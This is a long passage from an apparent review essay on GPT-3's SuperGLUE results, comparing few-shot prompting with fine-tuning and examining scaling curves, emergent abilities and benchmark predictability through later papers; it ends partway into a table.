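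But the total of 125,000 training examples is misleading for most of the benchmark, because 101,000 of them come from ReCoRD alone. The reply conceded that many of the training sets are tiny. BERT had about 8 times as many examples as GPT-3 on CB, 12 times as many on COPA and 17 times as many on WSC. The amount of data also doesn't explain which model won, and the kind of task seems to have mattered more. GPT-3 beat BERT by 19 points on ReCoRD, where BERT had more than 3,000 times as many examples, and lost on CB, where BERT's advantage in data was smallest.

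Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large. The plot behind this claim compares GPT-3's results on development data, a separate set of questions that researchers use while building a system, with BERT's results on the test set. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the caption that the two are not directly comparable, and nostalgebraist found it odd to plot them together anyway. With 32 examples, GPT-3 averaged 73.2 on the development data and 71.8 on the test set. That 1.4-point difference is half of its final lead over BERT, so the eight-example claim is less secure than it sounds.

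The argument that one model served every task is even weaker on a benchmark with only eight tasks. Eight fine-tuned copies of BERT-Large have about 2.7 billion parameters in total, and GPT-3 has 65 times as many. Matching its size would take more than 500 copies, each for a different task. A single general model does help with a task that nobody has prepared for, but SuperGLUE does not test that.

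### WiC and the wording of prompts

Another defence of GPT-3 was that the prompts were poor. nostalgebraist conceded this point. He thought "basically no effort" had gone into designing them for the original paper, and he knew that other people had since got much better results.

WiC seems to be an exception, at least in the effort spent on prompts. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for it, and none worked well. But a commenter in the thread reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC through "prompt programming", without fine-tuning. The comment gives no score, but if it means the gap to the best fine-tuned system, GPT-3 would have reached about 63%, raising its SuperGLUE average by less than two points. The overall ranking would not change, but the result would mean that GPT-3 could distinguish word senses to some extent and that the original prompts had failed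 to show it.

Other experiments make this plausible. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, asked a small version of BERT to name the country where a place is located. With the wording "[X] is located in which country? [Y]", where the model fills in Y, it was right 31% of the time. Adding "In" before the blank raised this to 51%.

A low score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a high score from a carefully chosen prompt is harder to interpret. Liu, Zheng and colleagues warn that finding the best wording often requires a large set of labelled questions, and in many cases amounts to fitting the prompt to the test. Someone who uses hundreds of labelled WiC questions to choose a prompt is using more than 32 examples.

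### Small models with 32 examples

nostalgebraist had made a stronger claim in the original thread. Fine-tuning, he wrote, was a remarkably effective way to get at what a model already knows, even with datasets not much larger than those in GPT-3's prompts. If he was right, the shortage of examples could not excuse GPT-3's score, because a small model would do well with 32 examples too.

Schick and Schütze (2020) tested almost exactly this a few months later in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*. They used ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters, and gave it 32 labelled examples for each SuperGLUE task. They could not use GPT-3's own examples, so they drew new ones at random.

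Their method, pattern-exploiting training or PET, turns each question into a text with a blank. For BoolQ, the model sees the passage, then "Question:" and the question, then "Answer:" and the blank, and the possible answers are words such as "yes" and "no". PET then has three steps:

1. For each way of phrasing the task, three copies of the model train on the 32 examples until the right word becomes more probable in the blank.
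2. All the copies together label up to 20,000 examples that have no labels.
3. A single final model trains on those labels.

A variant, iPET, repeats the labelling over several rounds with growing sets. On the SuperGLUE test set, PET averaged 74.0 and iPET 75.4, against 71.8 for GPT-3, which has 785 times as many parameters. Training took a few hours on one graphics processor.

This supports nostalgebraist, with several qualifications. PET needs unlabelled examples for its final model, and GPT-3 did not. In a separate test on three of the tasks, Schick and Schütze found that the copies from the first step did as well without unlabelled examples, but a user then has to keep every copy. The lead over GPT-3 is also small compared with the variation caused by which examples are drawn. With three different draws of 32, PET averaged 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 on those three tasks, and GPT-3 averaged 65.4.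 Almost all of iPET's advantage over PET comes from CB, whose test set has only 250 questions. Both methods remained about 14 points or more behind the best system trained on the full datasets, so the small number of examples did limit performance.

ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it does far more computation than its parameter count suggests. GPT-3 still took vastly more computation to run, but the factor of 785 in parameters overstates the difference.

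On WiC, PET scored 50.7% and iPET 49.3%, both near chance, like GPT-3. This weakens the idea that GPT-3's failure on the task was specific to prompting. Training a small model on 32 examples also failed, although BERT could learn the task reasonably well from 6,000.

Schick and Schütze also compared the two methods on a single model, which removes most of the other differences. They used XLNet because 32 examples did not fit in ALBERT's input. On CB, XLNet got 88.7% right after PET and 56.3% when the examples were only in the prompt. On RTE, the figures were 60.4% and 49.5%. Training on the examples clearly worked better for a model as small as XLNet, but smaller models gain less from examples in a prompt, so the difference might not have been as large for GPT-3.

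### The hundred-times estimate

Besides its training, ALBERT had the advantage of reading text in both directions, which led nostalgebraist to his best-known figure on this subject. BERT and ALBERT learn by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of the blank. T5, the 11-billion-parameter model behind many of the best SuperGLUE scores, also reads its input in both directions. GPT-3 uses only the text before the word it is predicting.

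WiC illustrates why this might matter. When GPT-3 processes "Room and board", it has not yet reached the second sentence or the question, so its representation of "board" cannot take them into account, and it cannot revise that representation later. A model that reads in both directions can use each sentence to interpret the other. Brown and colleagues suggested this difference as a possible reason for GPT-3's weak results on comparison tasks, and they expected a large bidirectional model to perform better than GPT-3 after fine-tuning.

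nostalgebraist put a number on it when a commenter told him that GPT-3 could apparently do very well on SuperGLUE with the right prompt. The paper that the commenter had linked was in fact about a new way of fine-tuning T5, and GPT-3 appeared in it only as a baseline. (The commenter had misread a graph and said so.) In his answer, nostalgebraist described GPT-3 as a measure of what it costs to choose a GPT-style model. A BERT- or T5-style model with N parameters, he estimated, should be roughly competitive with a GPT-style model with about 100 × N.

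The estimate combines the effects of two differences between GPT-3 and the fine-tuned models, how they read text and how they were adapted to the task, and the scores alone cannot separate them. Schick and Schütze offer some evidence, because they also tried PET on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. GPT-2 averaged 52.0 on CB, RTE and MultiRC, compared with 71.8 for ALBERT, so a GPT-style model did much worse even with the same training method and more parameters. However, the two models had learned from different texts, and GPT-2 could only use phrasings with the blank at the very end.

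"GPT Understands, Too" supports the opposite view. Liu, Zheng and colleagues thought researchers had underestimated GPT-style models because ordinary fine-tuning did not suit these models. Their method, P-tuning, uses adjustable vectors instead of words for part of the prompt. The network receives each word as a vector, or list of numbers, anyway, so an algorithm can search directly for the most useful numbers, even if they match no actual word. The algorithm adjusts the numbers gradually, as in ordinary training.

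They first tried this on factual questions, leaving the models unchanged. The largest GPT-2 answered 22.8% correctly with a handwritten prompt, 44.9% after fine-tuning and 54.4% with P-tuning. For an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM, P-tuning raised the score from 23.1% to 64.2%. The search for the vectors used a whole training set, so this was not few-shot prompting. But the facts had to come largely from what the models had already learned, and handwritten prompts had brought out less than half as many as P-tuning did.

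For SuperGLUE, Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained the vectors and the model together on the full datasets, leaving out ReCoRD. At two similar sizes, GPT-2 did about as well as BERT and sometimes better. If that is right, a suitably trained GPT-style model has almost no disadvantage at these sizes, and a large part of the factor of 100 came from prompting. The comparison only covers models with up to about 350 million parameters, though, and doesn't show whether the best BERT-style models of the time would still have been ahead.

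*P-Tuning v2* (2021) reported that a second, more efficient version of the method matched ordinary fine-tuning on SuperGLUE across a range of model sizes while adding only 0.1% as many parameters for each task. Earlier methods of this kind had done poorly on small models and matched fine-tuning only at around 10 billion parameters.

### PaLM, prompted and fine-tuned

The GPT-3 paper lacked a comparison between prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same very large model. Google made that comparison in April 2022 with PaLM, a GPT-style model with 540 billion parameters.

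With a few examples in the prompt, PaLM scored about 65% on WiC, well above GPT-3's chance-level score. Fine-tuning raised this to about 79%. On RTE, PaLM scored about 81% with prompting and 96% after fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller on tasks that GPT-3 had already done well on: 95% and 100% on COPA, and 93% and 94% on ReCoRD. Prompted scores had improved a great deal, but fine-tuned scores were still higher, with the largest gaps on tasks that involve comparing two texts.

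This fits nostalgebraist's expectation that fine-tuning a model of GPT-3's size would widen the gap, and it gives his estimate some support. Fine-tuned PaLM averaged 90.4 on the SuperGLUE test set, only about a point above T5, which is a forty-ninth of its size. Both models had the full training sets this time, so prompting cannot explain the small difference. The ratio is only a rough guide, because scores near the top of a benchmark leave little room for a better model to score higher.

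### Cheap fine-tuning against few-shot prompting

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) returned to the case where labelled examples are scarce. They compared prompting with a kind of fine-tuning that leaves nearly all of the model unchanged. Their method learns a few short lists of numbers for each task and multiplies signals inside the network by them, strengthening some and weakening others. It adjusts up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

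They applied it to T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and called the complete recipe T-Few. They tested T-Few on nine datasets, including COPA, CB, RTE, WiC and WSC from SuperGLUE. For each dataset, T-Few had the same number of examples as Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3, between 20 and 70.

The design avoided some weaknesses of earlier comparisons. Liu, Tam and colleagues drew five sets of examples for every dataset, in case one draw was lucky, and reported the median score across many phrasings instead of the best score. They also used the same settings for every task, because 30 labelled examples are too few to tune a method properly.

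T-Few did significantly better than few-shot prompting, even against models 16 times larger, as GPT-3 is compared with T0. On RAFT, a collection of practical classification tasks with few examples, it beat the previous best system by 6 points and was the first to exceed the human baseline.

Part of this advantage came from what T0 had learned before it was given the 20 to 70 examples. It had been trained on a large mixture of other labelled datasets written out as prompts. None of the nine test datasets was in that mixture, but T0 had learned to answer questions of a similar form, while GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. So the result is good evidence that someone with a few dozen examples could do better than prompting GPT-3, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning itself, because a GPT-style model with the same earlier training might also have responded better to prompts.

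### Small specialists and large general models in 2025

By 2025 the large models that people prompted had been through that kind of training and much more, so a sensible comparison had to use them instead of the original GPT-3. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) reports such a comparison by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. The task was to turn a plain-language request into an automated workflow, in a fixed format that a program can run. With good prompts, large models such as GPT-4o gave reasonable results, but a fine-tuned small model produced workflows that were 10% better on average.

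*Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification in the Era of LLMs?* (2025) compared fine-tuned BERT-like models with large language models on six difficult classification datasets and found that the fine-tuned models often did better. They were strongest where the label depended on recurring patterns in the text, while the large models did better where it depended on world knowledge or a deeper understanding of meaning.

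The large models in that second comparison had no examples in their prompts, which puts them at a disadvantage on tasks with unusual labels. Both studies also predate the models of 2026, and better general models may have narrowed the margins. The division of strengths is still plausible. A fixed format or a company's own set of categories is largely convention, and a model can learn a convention more completely from thousands of examples than from a prompt. A small model cannot learn broad knowledge from a few thousand labelled examples, so the large model has the advantage on questions that require it.

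## Whether the benchmark curves were flat, noisy or jumping

GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE, so whether larger models would catch up mattered a good deal to both sides. The best evidence in 2020 was Appendix H of the GPT-3 paper, where Brown and colleagues give every model's score on about fifty tasks, in a table and as curves plotted against model size. nostalgebraist thought many of these curves were levelling off or too noisy to read. dxu saw several that stayed flat and then rose sharply.

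### The exchange over Appendix H

nostalgebraist agreed with dxu that the central question was how few-shot prompting would fare as models grew. A clear trend with room to continue would have impressed him, but he did not see one. He sorted the tasks roughly as follows:

- Flat: the curve has a clear shape, has mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, and leaves a gap to fine-tuned models that seems unlikely to close. His examples were WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD, PIQA (everyday physics), OpenBookQA (elementary science), ANLI (whether one text follows from another) and at least five of the six reading comprehension tests.
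- Noisy: the benefit of scale might be large or close to zero. He named BoolQ, CB and WSC.
- Encouraging: COPA, ARC (school science exams), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), many translation tasks, tests close to plain text prediction, and artificial tasks such as unscrambling words.

The average over all tasks rises slowly and steadily with model size, but he thought it hid these differences. He also concluded that if transformers were ever to be part of a human-level AI, there would have to be a better way to extract the knowledge they contain, because few-shot scores on most tasks showed no clear trend toward human level.

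dxu asked how he could tell two explanations of a flat curve apart. Perhaps the architecture does not suit the task, in which case more parameters will hardly help. Or perhaps 175 billion parameters are still too few, and performance will rise sharply at some larger size, much as water suddenly freezes at a certain temperature. Until the rise comes, the curve looks the same in both cases.

Of course, one can say of any flat curve that it might rise later. dxu's argument was stronger than that because it pointed to eight tasks on which a late rise seemed to have happened already:

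- BoolQ was flat from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and jumped at 175 billion.
- CB and the third round of ANLI were noise up to 13 billion and then jumped.
- RTE and WSC were noise up to 2.7 billion and then improved regularly.
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, jumped at 1.3 billion and then improved at a roughly constant rate.
- Basic arithmetic, and a puzzle in which the model has to remove stray characters from a word, improved rapidly after about 7 billion.

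nostalgebraist wrote that this point had at first seemed "fair and important" to him. Then he went back to the graphs and found the jumps "obviously not distinguishable from noise". They looked like the bouncing around he would expect when each plotted point rests on too little data, and the SQuAD curve looked like the other reading comprehension curves with more noise. He did not want to argue further about it, since he thought they disagreed about how to read plots in general rather than about GPT-3.

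### Which jumps exceed sampling error

Neither of them did the calculation that would have settled part of this. A test contains only some of the questions that it might have contained, so a score is partly luck. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A rise of less than about twice that could easily be chance.

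CB has 56 questions in its development set. The 13-billion model got 37 right and GPT-3 got 46, so a jump of 16 points comes down to nine questions. The standard errors are 6.3 and 5.1 points, and that of the difference is 8.1. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Task | Questions | 13 billion | 175 billion | Rise | Standard error of the rise | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
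| CB | 56 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,500 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Brown and colleagues give the figure of 1,500 questions and estimate an error of 1.2 points for a single ANLI score, which agrees with the formula. The ANLI release has 1,200 questions in this round, which would make the rise 2.9 standard errors. The true standard errors are probably a little smaller, because both models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

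On BoolQ, GPT-3's gain over the 13-billion-parameter model is clearly larger than chance would explain. nostalgebraist had called BoolQ very noisy, but with more than 3,000 questions it was one of the least noisy tests in the appendix. The gain on ANLI also exceeds chance, though less clearly, in the third round, which dxu picked and which was the best of the three. In the first two rounds GPT-3 gained only 3.5 and 1.4 points, and with 1,000 questions each, neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

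CB is a borderline case. Among about fifty tasks, roughly one should rise by two standard errors through luck alone, and dxu was looking for the largest rises. The smaller models' scores also support nostalgebraist. From 350 million to 13 billion parameters, six models got 33, 30, 39, 38, 34 and 37 questions right, about as much scatter as chance would produce if all six were equally good. Still, GPT-3 got 46 right, well above all of them, and a real improvement is the more likely explanation. The size of that improvement is very uncertain, because GPT-3 scored 75.6% on the separate test set of 250 questions, which would reduce its gain over the 13-billion-parameter model from 16 points to under 10.

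dxu's description of RTE and WSC fits the numbers less well. From 2.7 billion parameters upward, the four RTE scores are 56.3, 49.5, 60.6 and 72.9, which is a large rise but not a regular one. For WSC they are 62.5, 67.3, 75.0 and 75.0, with no gain at all in the last step.

dxu was right that the BoolQ gain was not noise, but it is poor evidence of anything like a phase change. Excluding the smallest model, which scored below chance, the score rose by 16.9 points from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, or about 6.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would have scored 70.4%, and it scored 70.2%. The curve looks flat before the end mainly because the 2.7-billion model scored about four points higher than a steady climb would predict. It then seems to jump because OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

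### Prompt wording as a second source of noise

The standard errors above account only for the choice of questions. Each point in Appendix H also depends on one training run and on the prompt, and the prompt could matter more than the questions. On BoolQ, GPT-3 scored 77.5% with 32 examples and 60.5% with none. The zero-shot score was nearly six points below that of the 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too large a difference to be explained by sampling error. Someone who looked only at the zero-shot curve would have concluded that scale had made the model worse at yes/no questions.

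On WiC, every model from the smallest to GPT-3 has a zero-shot score of 0.00, although random guessing would get about half the questions right. A model that simply didn't know the answers would not get hundreds of two-way questions all wrong, so the prompt or the scoring must have failed, and the scores don't show whether the models could tell word senses apart.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives an idea of how much wording matters. It introduced FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters and further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, and tested it with up to ten wordings of each task. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN averaged 64.1% on CB, with a spread of 14.7 points between wordings. With examples, the spread fell to 4.4 points on CB, and it was 0.8 points on BoolQ and 2.2 on the third round of ANLI.

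If wording affected OpenAI's models as much as it affected FLAN with examples, and independently for each model, the rise on CB shrinks from 2.0 to 1.6 standard errors and the rise on ANLI from 3.2 to 1.6, while the rise on BoolQ is still 4.7. This estimate is rough because the two OpenAI models had the same wording, so some of the effect cancels out, but GPT-3 had no training on instructions and was probably more sensitive to phrasing than FLAN. On these figures, only the jump on BoolQ is beyond reasonable doubt, and it is the only one of the three that lies on a steady trend.

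Repeating each test with several wordings and several draws of examples would have distinguished the two readings much better than looking at the curves. nostalgebraist had complained that another of the paper's plots lacked error bars, and the same complaint applies to these curves.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, who wrote about AI forecasting, analyzed the same data more systematically in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He wanted to know how the scores would change if developers simply kept making GPT-style models larger. He pointed out that the scaling laws did not directly predict this, because they predict loss on next-token prediction and benchmarks test different tasks.

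He therefore worked in two steps. The scaling law gives the loss of a model that does not yet exist, and the eight models in the paper show how scores change as loss falls. To put different benchmarks on one scale, he expressed each score as the share of the distance covered between random guessing and a perfect result:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

On this scale, GPT-3's score of 77.5% on BoolQ, where chance is 50%, becomes 0.55. Its score of 40.2% on the third round of ANLI, where chance is 33.3%, becomes 0.10. He averaged similar benchmarks, which evens out some of the noise, and then fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the results. He thought the S-shaped curves were more realistic because progress usually slows near the top of a scale.

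Most groups of benchmarks improved smoothly, and at similar rates, as loss fell, but arithmetic, the word puzzles and ANLI barely improved until the lowest losses. Finnveden thought arithmetic and the word puzzles rose suddenly because they are narrow, so a model that has found the trick gets nearly every question right. GPT-3's results made him think it less likely that a little more scale would bring a large jump across a wide range of tasks.

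He forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's training compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times. At 2020 prices, the low estimate would cost about a billion dollars and the higher range 100 billion to a trillion, though he expected better hardware and methods to lower the cost a great deal.

A commenter who worked in language research warned against reading too much into scores near the human level. People disagree about many of the answers in such datasets, especially about whether one text implies another, so a model can match the human score by giving plausible answers without detecting what would make a careful person prefer one over another. The commenter was also suspicious of the late rise on ANLI. People had written its questions to fool the models of the time, so a fair repetition would use questions written to fool GPT-3, and the small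 improvement might then disappear. Another participant replied that after enough rounds of this, the questions would be ones that hardly anybody asks in practice.

### Where the flat tasks ended up

In April 2022 Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graphs, and its results broadly continued the curves he had drawn. PaLM used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, which should lower loss by about a tenth according to the GPT-3 paper's formula. The table gives few-shot scores, with PaLM's rounded, for the tasks that nostalgebraist had called flat. It includes all six reading comprehension tests because nostalgebraist did not say which one he might exempt.

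| Task | 13 billion | GPT-3 | PaLM | Best fine-tuned score in the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 51.1 | 55.3 | 65 | 76.1 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 69.3 | 74.8 | 86 | 88.2 |
| ReCoRD | 88.9 | 89.0 | 93 | 92.5 |
| PIQA | 79.9 | 82.3 | 85 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.8 | 65.4 | 68 | 87.2 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 51 | 48.3 |
| RACE-m (middle school exams) | 58.1 | 58.1 | 72 | 93.1 |
| RACE-h (high school exams) | 45.1 | 46.8 | 55 | 90.0 |
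| DROP (questions that need counting or sums) | 32.3 | 36.5 | 71 | 89.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 67.7 | 69.8 | 83 | 93.0 |
| QuAC (conversation) | 40.9 | 44.3 | 48 | 74.4 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 79.9 | 85.0 | 82 | 90.7 |

Nostalgebraist's list wrongly included PIQA. GPT-3 had already beaten the fine-tuned score that Brown and colleagues report for it, so there was no gap to close, although Brown and colleagues suspected that some of the questions had been in the training data.

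The rest of the curves got steeper. The twelve scores rose by about 3 points on average between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3, which had over 13 times the compute, and by about 9 points between GPT-3 and PaLM, for a smaller increase in compute. Without DROP, where the score nearly doubled, the second average is still about 7 points. PaLM also had different training data and prompts, and usually fewer examples, so scale cannot explain all of this gain. Still, extending the flat-looking ends of these curves in 2020 would have given predictions that were too low for most of them.

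He was closer to the truth about the gaps with fine-tuned scores. PaLM reached the fine-tuned scores of 2020 on ReCoRD and ANLI and came close on MultiRC. It remained 11 points behind on WiC, 19 on OpenBookQA and more than 25 on QuAC and RACE-h. On CoQA it did worse than GPT-3.

Scores rose on all the tasks he had called noisy. PaLM scored about 89% on each of BoolQ, CB and WSC, compared with GPT-3's 77.5%, 82.1% and 75.0%. For CB in particular, this makes it hard to maintain that the benefit of scale might be near zero.

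Other methods later closed some of the remaining gaps. In July 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 scored about 88% on RACE-h with five examples in the prompt, close to the fine-tuned 90.0%. Claude 2 had been trained on human feedback, so its score is not a further point on GPT-3's curve. FLAN had already suggested that further training could produce gains that greater size had not. Although smaller than GPT-3, it averaged 47.0% on the third round of ANLI without any examples, nearly seven points more than GPT-3 with fifty. This fits nostalgebraist's view that models of this kind were more capable than few-shot prompts showed.

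By then it had also become harder to place models on the old graphs. In *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (May 2023) could add GPT-4 on only a handful of benchmarks. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, and 96.3% on the harder part of ARC, up from 79.3% and 51.5% for GPT-3. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at several tens of times GPT-3's. If those estimates are about right, scores on some benchmarks came close to perfect well before the thousandfold increase that Finnveden had forecast as the minimum. However, his forecast assumed more of the same kind of training, and GPT-4 was also trained with better data and human feedback.

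### Emergent abilities

dxu's second explanation got a name in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In their examples, few-shot scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it. They collected dozens of cases from several families of models, among them arithmetic, unscrambling words and exam questions in many subjects.

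One of Wei and colleagues' cases was WiC, the first task nostalgebraist had listed as flat. With one example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance at any size, and PaLM did so only in its largest version. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it read text in only one direction. Wei and colleagues noted that a larger model was enough to get above chance, even though it still read text that way.

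This answers dxu's question very directly, and in dxu's favour. However, 65% is a modest score on a task with two possible answers, and it took eight times GPT-3's compute. Google's next model, PaLM 2, scored only about 67% in 2023. More scale showed that the architecture did not make the task impossible, but did not close the gap to fine-tuned models.

In later discussions of such results, people have also pointed to the horizontal axis, which usually shows model size or compute on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters looks only slightly wider than the step from 1.3 to 13 billion, though it adds 162 billion parameters instead of about 12 billion. An ability that grew in proportion to the number of parameters would therefore look almost flat at first and then bend sharply upward at the end.

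### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Steady progress on single tokens then looks like this:

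| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

The first column rises by the same amount each time, while the second hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. A metric that gives partial credit, such as the number of tokens that need correcting, would show steady improvement.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave OpenAI's models partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sharp rises in performance became smooth. With more test questions, even small models scored slightly above chance where earlier results had seemed to show no ability. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest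 probability. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

The puzzle about removing stray characters in Appendix H, which Brown and colleagues scored by exact match, is a good example of this. The models from 1.3 billion parameters upward got 4.2%, 6.6%, 11.0%, 27.3% and 67.2% right. The odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose by a factor of 8.6 between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and by a factor of 5.5 between 13 and 175 billion, a somewhat larger step in size. Measured in odds, improvement slowed slightly, although the percentages seem to jump late.

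The objection applies less to BoolQ, CB and ANLI, where the model only chooses between two or three answers, so small errors can't multiply over a long answer. Accuracy can still hide progress on these tasks, since a model's confidence in a wrong answer may fall for a long time before it switches to the right one.

A jump can matter even if another metric shows a smooth curve. Someone who needs an exact sum has little use for an answer with only most of the digits right. Dxu's practical point, that a model may be useless at a task at one size and good at it at the next, still holds. The objection does undermine the ideas that something abrupt must have happened inside the model and that nobody could have predicted the jump with finer measurements.

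In "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues disputed that metrics fully explain the jumps. They compared models of different sizes at the same loss and found that the models performed about equally well on many tasks. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

### Predicting scores from loss

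If a score follows from loss and loss follows from compute, a developer should be able to forecast the score before training the model. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI claimed some success with this. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a subset of programming problems. The forecast was good for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

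Average scores are much easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. "How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?" (Owen, 2024) extended existing trends to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. This matches the pattern nostalgebraist described in 2020, when he contrasted the steady average with the disorderly curves for individual tasks.

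In "Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues offered an explanation of why accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer improves quite predictably with scale. But accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which can rise as well, so predicting accuracy requires predicting those too. If the correct answer's probability rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer's rises from 15% to 25%, the model still gets the question wrong. Each step in converting the raw probability to a right-or-wrong score weakens the relation with scale.

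In "Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders", Bhagia, Liu and colleagues predicted accuracy in two steps, much as Finnveden had. They trained a series of small models, used them to predict larger models' loss on a task's correct answers, and then predicted accuracy from that loss. The small models took about 1% of the compute of the larger ones, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions came within 2 points of the true accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but were worse on tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training.

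Lourie, Hu and Cho were less hopeful in "Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks" (2025). They reanalyzed published data and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores were noisy, moved the wrong way, showed no trend or rose suddenly, which includes every curve shape argued over in 2020. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's setup could change the shape of the curve.

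Krajewski and colleagues disagreed in December 2025, in "Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training". They fitted accuracy directly to training compute, holding the number of tokens per parameter fixed. A simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy worked well on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. It also extrapolated better than the two-step method of predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, in which errors can build up. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues trained a consistent family of models and chose well-established benchmarks, whereas Lourie and colleagues asked how often a trend appears across a wide range of tasks and setups. Appendix H covers one family of models, but it is closer to Lourie and colleagues' setting because it has dozens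 of very different tests, some of them tiny.

In "Signal and Noise" (2025), Heineman and colleagues measured how well a benchmark separates good models from bad ones, and compared this with how much a model's score moves from one training step to the next. Benchmarks with less of this noise gave more accurate forecasts. Heineman and colleagues recommended dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, averaging a model's results over several points late in its training, and sometimes replacing accuracy with a measure closer to loss.

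## Whether GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt

Only two plots in the GPT-3 paper show score against K, the number of examples in the prompt. On his first reading, nostalgebraist noticed just one and took it as a sign that GPT-3 was hardly learning from its examples.

### The two plots

The plot nostalgebraist noticed shows GPT-3's average score on the SuperGLUE development data with up to 32 examples in the prompt. He wrote that one example was better than none, but that the plot was otherwise "a pretty flat line". The paper's appendix gives the averages for all eight models with three different numbers of examples.

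| Parameters | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 32 | Gain from the first example | Gain from the other 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 13.8 | −4.2 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
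| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 10.7 | 4.3 |

He was right about the shape of the plot, since GPT-3 gained 10.7 points from the first example and only 4.3 from the other 31. But more than half of the first gain comes from WiC, the word-sense task on which every model had a zero-shot score of 0.00. With one example, GPT-3 got 48.6% of the WiC questions right, about as many as it would have by guessing. It had learned from the example what an answer looks like, but apparently nothing about word senses. On the other seven tasks, the first example added 5.3 points on average and the next 31 added 3.9, so the later examples helped more, relative to the first, than the plot suggests.

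Larger models tend to gain more from the examples after the first, but the gain from the first example has no clear relation to model size. With 32 examples instead of one, the smallest model did worse and GPT-3 improved the most.

The plot that nostalgebraist had missed is near the beginning of the paper and covers only the puzzle about removing stray characters from a word, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The appendix gives these percentages of correct answers:

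| Parameters | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 100 |
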